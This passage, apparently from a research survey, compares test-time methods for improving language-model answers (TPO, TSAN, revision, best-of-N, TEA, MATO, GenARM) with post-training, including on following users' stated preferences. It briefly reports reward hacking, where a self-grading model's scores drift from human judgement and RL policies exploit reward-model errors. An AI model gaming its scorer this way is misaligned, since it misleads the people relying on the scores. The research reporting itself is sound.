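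TPO failed with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average score of its new answers fell as the rounds went on. Li and colleagues conclude that the model must be good enough at following instructions to interpret a critique and act on it. TPO can still return a first draft from the pool, which limits the damage, but then the extra rounds achieve nothing. REAR improved the same model's answers by selection alone.

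### TSAN: composing an answer from several drafts

TPO improves one answer at a time. If one draft has the best study schedule and another the best advice on finding partners, it would make sense to combine them. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, add this step to the loop. Their method, TSAN, works like this:

1. Draw several answers, score them with a reward model and take the top four.
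2. Have a language model write an analysis of how well each one addresses the question, with its strengths and weaknesses.
3. Have a model compose a new answer from the four, guided by the analysis.
4. Critique the new answer, turn the critique into instructions and write four revised versions.
5. Score everything, take the top four again and repeat. At the end, return the highest-scoring answer from any round.

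TSAN is named after the attention mechanism inside language models, which computes numerical weights and uses them to average pieces of information. In TSAN, the "attention scores" are a written comparison, and the "attention heads" are the parallel rewrites in step 4. It uses no numerical weights or averages.

These are the results after five rounds. Arena-Hard 2 is a newer version of the benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

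| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| with TPO | 22.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| with TSAN | 17.1 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 70.3 | 61.6 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| with TPO | 72.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| with TSAN | 75.9 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |

On gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, TSAN beat TPO on all seven of the paper's measures. On the Llama model, the results were mixed, with TPO ahead on the raw win rate and in mathematics. According to the abstract, TSAN outperforms Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct after three rounds, but it does so on only four of the seven measures.

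The Llama results are also hard to trust because the starting scores are so low. The SFT model solved 22.0% of MATH-500 in Mo and colleagues' tests, compared with 61.8% in the TPO paper. They used a version compressed to about four bits per weight, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mistral-Small, which they don't label as compressed, scored 27.6% in their tests and 57.6% in the TPO paper. Some of the gains may therefore come from compensating for problems in the experimental setup.

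Length is again a concern. With Qwen-3-Plus, TSAN raised the raw win rate from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. In one of the paper's examples, some of the revised answers still contain working headings that the user didn't request, such as "Key Features Summary".

Mo and colleagues report that TSAN, unlike TPO, improved the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a small model than acting on an abstract critique. The comparison between TSAN and TPO is informative only if both papers tracked the average score of the new answers, because the best score so far can never fall. TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs (thousand trillion operations) per question, compared with 9.3 for TPO.

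*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) tests composition more cleanly, without rounds of critique. Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, wrote five answers and then combined them into one. On open-ended prompts, in 9 of 11 languages, the combined answers did better against Gemini 2.5 Pro than the answers a reward model scored highest among the same five. In translation into German, Russian and Chinese, they even beat the candidate that scored highest against the reference translation, which no selection method could have done. But the composing model apparently has to be above a certain size, and the approach had limits on tightly constrained mathematics problems.

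Composition sometimes just reproduces one of its inputs. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026), a model had to combine three predictions of how a particular person would answer a question. It copied one of them exactly in 38% of tasks with one kind of information about the person and in 52% with another.

### Sequential revision and parallel sampling

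Without a reward model, revision looks less promising. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on 30 competition math problems, a majority vote among independent solutions beat asking the model to answer again or to find and fix its own mistakes.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on newer models and counted the cost of every call. In the revision method, the model critiqued its own answer and rewrote it unless it found nothing wrong. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% with one answer, 80.0% with revision and 86.7% when it wrote three answers and chose among them. Revision cost about half as much as the three answers, so it isn't clear which is the better value. On programming tasks, revision lowered the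 same model's accuracy from 99% to 98%. Qwen3-Next-80B solved one fewer mathematics problem with revision, and its programming accuracy didn't change.

Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for when revision pays. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

gain = (1 − p) · r − p · d

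which is positive when p is below r/(r + d). If revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones, it helps as long as fewer than 75% of first answers are correct. At p = 60% it gains 6 percentage points, and at p = 90% it loses 6. TPO and TSAN reduce d by keeping the earlier drafts, so a bad rewrite does harm only if the reward model overrates it.

Letting a model grade its own work may be especially risky. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies essay editing in which the same model wrote and graded the essays, and finds that its scores drifted away from human scores.

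### Adding a stated preference

A developer could put "I dislike games" into the prompts for the first drafts, the critique and the rewrite. Li and colleagues note that TPO's prompts can include style constraints, but neither they nor Mo and colleagues test a user's stated preference.

The scorer would also have to take the preference into account. Suppose a general reward model scores two drafts containing games at 2.0 and 1.6, and the study-group draft at 1.2. TPO then labels the study-group draft "rejected" and prompts the model to explain what is wrong with it, so the next drafts may contain even more games. A personalised scorer such as P-GenRM could avoid this. So could the REAR score, though it might favour rewrites that merely restate the preference. Zhang and colleagues did not include a revision method among their baselines.

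The most direct test is in PrefEval, where Zhao and colleagues had models answer, check whether they had followed the stated preference, and revise. On written answers, this worked better than answering without extra prompting but worse than a one-sentence reminder to follow the preference.

Revision often lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In the shortest conversations, six models chose correctly 85% to 95% of the time without revision. With it, five of them did worse, one falling from 91% to 73%, and the sixth did not change. This fits the formula, since there were few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones that revision could spoil. Zhao and colleagues found that when models failed to recall the preference, they often invented one and switched to a different option. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may revise more reliably.

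Revision has worked better with examples of a user's writing. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B wrote reviews in the style of particular Yelp, Goodreads and Amazon users. A second model, Qwen-2.5-14B, read earlier reviews by the user and by others who had reviewed the same item, then commented on the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance. After each rewrite, it compared the new draft with the previous one and kept the better one. The method needs no reward model and no training for individual users.

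After five rounds, an LLM judge's score for similarity to the user's real review had risen by 9% to 12% over the first draft, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. The score rose more with a stronger critic. On Yelp, it rose from 0.496 to 0.521 when the 8-billion-parameter Llama model criticised its own drafts, and to 0.590 when GPT-5 mini criticised them. So the small model that failed with TPO could benefit from feedback here, perhaps because the critic had real examples and four specific things to check. The critic has much less information when a user has only typed "I dislike games", but a violation of that preference should be easier to spot than a slightly wrong tone.

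## Comparison with post-training

Developers can train a model on one particular preference, such as avoiding games, but they have to repeat the training for every new preference. Alternatively, they can train the model once to follow whatever preference a user states.

### Training a model to follow stated preferences

Zhao and colleagues tried the general kind of training in the PrefEval paper, using the small model Mistral-7B:

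1. Put each preference directly before its question, add the one-sentence reminder to follow it, and record the model's answer.
2. Insert 0, 5 or 10 turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer in this longer conversation.
4. Test it without the reminder on the four of PrefEval's 20 topics that were not in the training data.

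All the training answers came from the model itself, under easy conditions, so the training mainly taught it to answer the same way under harder ones. The fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the previous best method for this model, which searches the conversation for the five exchanges most similar to the question and repeats them in the prompt. Training with ten inserted turns also carried over to conversations with 70, much better than training with fewer turns did. While the fine-tuned model was writing, its attention weight on the part of the conversation containing the preference was up to 4.97% higher.

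Test-time selection scored much lower than fine-tuning in long conversations. REAR's tree search scored 20.7 out of 100 with ten inserted turns and 7.2 with 100 turns. The two experiments used different models, judges and topics, so the size of the gap is unclear. There is reason to expect a gap, though, because REAR can only magnify the model's response to the preference, which may be very weak after a long conversation, whereas fine-tuning strengthens that response. A developer could run REAR on the fine-tuned model, but neither paper tests this.

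The fine-tuning may also cause over-personalisation, which the experiment couldn't detect because the preference always applies in PrefEval.

### How much room stronger models leave

Other methods can add less when a model already follows a preference prompt well. Zhao and colleagues tested three stronger models on restaurant questions, with and without the reminder.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
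|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With the reminder, OpenAI's o1-preview followed the preference 98% of the time even after 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, so selection could add at most two percentage points. This result is partly due to test-time scaling, because the model writes out reasoning before it answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this may make the comparison unfair. All three models date from 2024.

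Models have more room to improve when users don't state their preferences. Guo and colleagues gave newer models about 37,000 tokens of conversation in which users only hinted at their preferences. The models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, but their scores were typically lower and closer to chance when they saw one option at a time and had to judge whether it was suitable.

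They suspect that models can often pick the right option without knowing the preference, because when the user dislikes something, the three wrong options all share the disliked feature and the right one stands out. REAR's results on implicit choices also come from four-option questions, so they may overstate how well the model used the preference.

Guo and colleagues also tested preferences that users never expressed but that could be inferred from ones they had. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may want eco-friendly cleaning supplies too. The models did even worse on these. Raising λ doesn't directly help, because the system must first infer which preference to put in the prompt.

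Post-training also affects how much weight a model gives to a stated preference. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) studied cases where people's stated preferences and past choices pointed to different decisions. An AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 was significantly more likely to follow the stated preference than one built on GPT-5.4. The paper connects this to the companies' training methods, though the two models differ in many other ways. With a difference like this, setting λ = 20 in REAR could be suitable for one model and excessive for another.

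### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

A developer with a good scorer can use it either to select answers or to train the model. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the RLHF optimum raises the average score by √(2·KL) standard deviations. At 1.84 nats, the KL bound for best-of-16, this is 1.92 standard deviations, while best-of-16 gains 1.77. Perfect training would therefore gain about 8% more than selection for the same KL divergence, and the user would need to generate only one answer per prompt instead of 16.

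Real training falls well short of this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used the smaller ones for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning (RL). With d = √KL, the reward according to the large model followed these curves:

best-of-N: d · (α − β·d)

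RL: d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall as the policy exploits the small model's errors. RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and more before its results began to decline.

RL training can change a model's wording in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without making the answers better or worse. A higher KL divergence therefore doesn't show that RL produces worse answers, and Gao and colleagues concluded that it is a poor way to compare RL with best-of-N sampling. The relationship between the small reward model's score and the large reward model's score was similar for both methods, so a scorer that is unreliable for selecting answers is unlikely to be safe for training.

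Comparisons of quality often give the two sides different amounts of computation, as when TPO beat a DPO-trained model.

### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a model to give the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected, but in a single attempt. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

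Other methods use the known form of the target distribution. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by about N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of newly sampled answers that score lower. A few extra samples give an estimate of u.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution, repeating the training with a small N instead of using a large one. If a fresh answer scores below some level with probability F, the best of four does so with probability F⁴. If the model learns the best-of-4 distribution exactly and the developer distils best-of-4 again, the probability becomes F¹⁶, the same as for best-of-16. Each round multiplies the effective N by four, although training errors can build up across rounds.

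*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) also learns from the worst answer. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original one. If the trained model matches best-of-N exactly, this log-ratio is higher for the best of N samples than for the worst by an average of

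(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

For N = 8, the difference is about 18.1 nats. The method trains the model towards this difference while raising the probability of the best answer. N determines the target, whereas DPO needs a value for β, which developers usually tune.

Distillation fixes both N and the scorer at training time, and the model also learns the scorer's mistakes. In the quiz example, a model that perfectly imitated best-of-1,000 would nearly always suggest the quiz.

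Best-of-N sampling can still improve a distilled model, but with diminishing returns. Taking the best of 16 answers from a model that exactly imitates best-of-16 is equivalent to taking the best of 256 from the original model. If scores are normally distributed, the first selection raises the expected score to 1.77 standard deviations above the original average, and the second adds only 1.06, for a total of about 2.83.

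For stated preferences, a developer could run REAR on thousands of different preferences and fine-tune the model on the chosen answers. The PrefEval experiment did something similar, but used a reminder instead of selection to get the training answers. If the training carried over to new preferences, users would get some of REAR's benefit without the model generating 16 answers each time. Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

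### Training a model whose answers will be ranked

Ordinary post-training raises the average score of a single answer, which may not be the best way to prepare a model for best-of-N sampling. Suppose two models have normally distributed scores, the first with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first model is better if the user sees a single answer. If the user sees the best of four answers, the two models are about equal, and with the best of 16, the second model has the higher expected score, 1.77 compared with 1.38.

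Li and colleagues therefore train directly for the best of N answers. The difficulty is that a system may draw hundreds of answers to a question once it is in use, while training has to cover many questions and can afford far fewer answers for each. Their method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), estimates the best of many answers from a smaller group:

1. Draw 64 answers to a question and score them.
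2. Take the top quarter and calculate its lowest score r, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ.
3. Estimate the expected best of N scores as μ + c·σ, where c depends on N and assumes a normal upper tail. For N = 128, c is about 2.7.
4. Give each answer in the top quarter, with score s, the weight (s − r) + c/(2σ) · [(s − μ)² − (r − μ)²].
5. Set negative weights and the weights of all other answers to zero, then subtract the group's average weight from every answer's weight.
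6. Train the model to make answers with positive results more likely and the rest less likely.

The squared term strongly favours the highest-scoring answers. If the scores are normally distributed, only answers more than about 1.5 standard deviations above the average keep a positive weight in step 4, which is about four out of 64. An answer 2.5 standard deviations above the average gets nearly three times the weight of one at 2.

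The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general instructions. One baseline was GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer's score with its group's average. GRPO-Z also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The table gives reward-model scores for different numbers of test-time samples.

| Training | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
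| GRPO | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO-Z | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

GRPO-Z is the more informative baseline because it scores almost as well as TEA on single answers. TEA's lead grows from 0.13 points with one answer to about 0.6 with 16 or more, as expected from training for the upper tail. By interpolation, TEA needs about 180 answers to match GRPO-Z with 256.

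The effect was clearer with Qwen3-4B. Selecting from 128 answers instead of generating only one added 8.7 points for the GRPO-trained model and 11.4 for the TEA-trained one, so the TEA-trained model gained more from selection.

In Li and colleagues' comparison of ten training runs on the Llama model, choosing among answers mattered more than the training method. The runs' single-answer scores all lay within 2.3 points of one another, while drawing two answers instead of one added at least 3 points in every run. However, the same reward model guided the training, selected the answers and graded them, which probably exaggerates the benefit of selection.

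The differences were smaller when an LLM, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, judged the responses. With 128 samples, the reward model scored TEA above GRPO on 78% of questions, while the judge preferred TEA on 61%. The judge preferred TEA to GRPO-Z on 136 of 250 questions, which could be chance.

A model can be trained with far fewer samples than it draws at test time. One trained with 16 answers per question still beat its GRPO counterpart by 0.87 points when both drew 512 at test time. But setting N to 512 in the formula worked worse than setting it to 128, even with 512 test-time samples. Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between bias and noise, since a higher N puts more weight on a few extreme scores.

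None of these experiments involved a user's stated preference. Using REAR as the scorer would add a complication, because training changes the log-probabilities used to compute the score. In Zhang and He's main experiment, selection still helped after LoRA training, which is some evidence that personalized training and selection work together.

### Balancing two preferences

A user may also want to decide how much each of several preferences counts. Luo and colleagues compared MATO with three methods that require training, using Qwen3-8B and two preferences, helpfulness and humour:

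- MORLHF trains a separate model by RL for each combination of weights.
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes one model with the preferences and their weights in the prompt.
- MOD trains one model per preference and mixes their token probabilities as they write.

Two reward models scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for humour. The researchers shifted the weight from all helpfulness to all humour in steps of 0.2.

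The trained methods gave smoother control, with results that moved evenly from helpful to humorous as the weights changed. OPAD and writing the weights into the prompt both gave high scores but uneven control. MATO had the best trade-off of the training-free methods, and it generally scored higher than the trained models.

This last result is surprising, because the trained methods used the same two reward models for training and evaluation. Luo and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differed too much, but both came from HH-RLHF, so the difference should be small. They also say that the trained models tended to exploit weaknesses in the reward models, which could explain poor answers but should have raised the scores.

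Another possible explanation is the training data. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and Qwen3-8B may already write better answers than those in the dataset, in which case learning to imitate the dataset would make the model worse. This could apply to RiC, which uses supervised fine-tuning, and to the other two methods if their training also began with supervised fine-tuning.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a story about nuclear physics, with a weight of 0.7 on humour. The MORLHF model writes that it isn't sure it should and then repeats itself. MATO produces a story about a Dr. Atom who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy. A better-trained model might have done much better than the MORLHF model, so the experiment is weak evidence against training in general.

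The trained methods also cover only the preferences that developers trained them on. Luo and colleagues left these methods out of their main test, which used 107 preferences, because each preference would have required training.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while test-time methods cost a little more for every token. Luo and colleagues report the figures needed to compare them. MATO needs no training and takes 0.16 seconds per token with two preferences, so the break-even point is

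training time / (0.16 seconds − the trained method's seconds per token)

| Trained method | Training hours | Seconds per token | Break-even in tokens | Break-even in 300-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 143.8 | 0.05 | 4.7 million | 15,700 |
| RiC | 3.4 | 0.05 | 111,000 | 370 |
| MOD | 131.4 | 0.12 | 11.8 million | 39,000 |

MATO uses less total time up to the break-even point. For someone who gets 20 answers a day, that point comes after about 19 days against RiC and more than two years against MORLHF. A service that gives a million answers a day would pass the break-even point against MORLHF in 23 minutes, if all its users had the same preferences.

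These numbers are rough because the paper doesn't state whether the hours are elapsed time or GPU-hours. If they are elapsed time on eight GPUs and MATO runs on one, the break-even points are eight times as high. Whether the 144 hours for MORLHF cover one combination of weights or all six is also unclear. Six RL runs in 144 hours would be surprisingly fast, since MOD needed about 131 hours for only two preferences. If the figure covers one run, training all six would take about 860 hours and the break-even point would rise to 28 million tokens.

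Faster decoding also favours MATO. Running its passes in parallel takes 0.12 seconds per token, which raises the break-even points to 7.4 million tokens for MORLHF and 175,000 for RiC. MOD would never break even, because it takes as long per token as MATO. However, parallel passes reduce the waiting time more than the total computation. Servers also usually answer many users at once, which reduces the processing time per token for every method and raises the break-even points further.

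The same calculation works for REAR, though its timings come from different hardware. Best-of-16 adds 2.6 seconds per question, so the added time would equal RiC's 3.4 hours of training after about 4,700 questions.

The number of users who benefit from the training matters more than any of these corrections. Training for a preference that only one user has, such as a dislike of games, will rarely be worthwhile. Training a model to follow stated preferences in general, as in the PrefEval experiment, benefits every user, and a large service would recover the cost quickly. Test-time methods then have to improve on a model already trained this way.

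### Small trained guides for a frozen model

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a much smaller model to steer it. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) trains a guide on comparisons between answers, like an ordinary reward model, but the guide gives a score to every possible next token. The system then draws each token with

new probability ∝ π_base(token) · π_guide(token)^(1/β)

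where π_guide is the guide's own next-token distribution and β sets how strongly it steers. This avoids the problem of judging unfinished answers with a reward model that has only seen finished ones. The paper reports results on a par with training the main model.

A guide can add little computation. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter guide adds about 10% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Steering by running the large model twice, with and without the preference, adds 100%. The same guide can also serve several main models if they divide text into the same tokens as the guide.

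GenARM needs a separate guide for each preference. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single guide that takes the weights of the different preferences as an input, so users can change the balance without retraining. But the list of preferences is still fixed in advance and is unlikely to include a preference like a dislike of games.

Other trained helpers accept preferences that were not in their training data. Luo and colleagues list two, PAD and MetaAligner. PAD's reward model takes the preference as an input and guides the main model's decoding, while MetaAligner rewrites finished answers to suit any stated preference. Either could in principle handle "I dislike games" without further training. Luo and colleagues didn't compare MATO with any of these helpers, so it isn't clear whether the helpers would improve on a preference prompt enough to justify training them.
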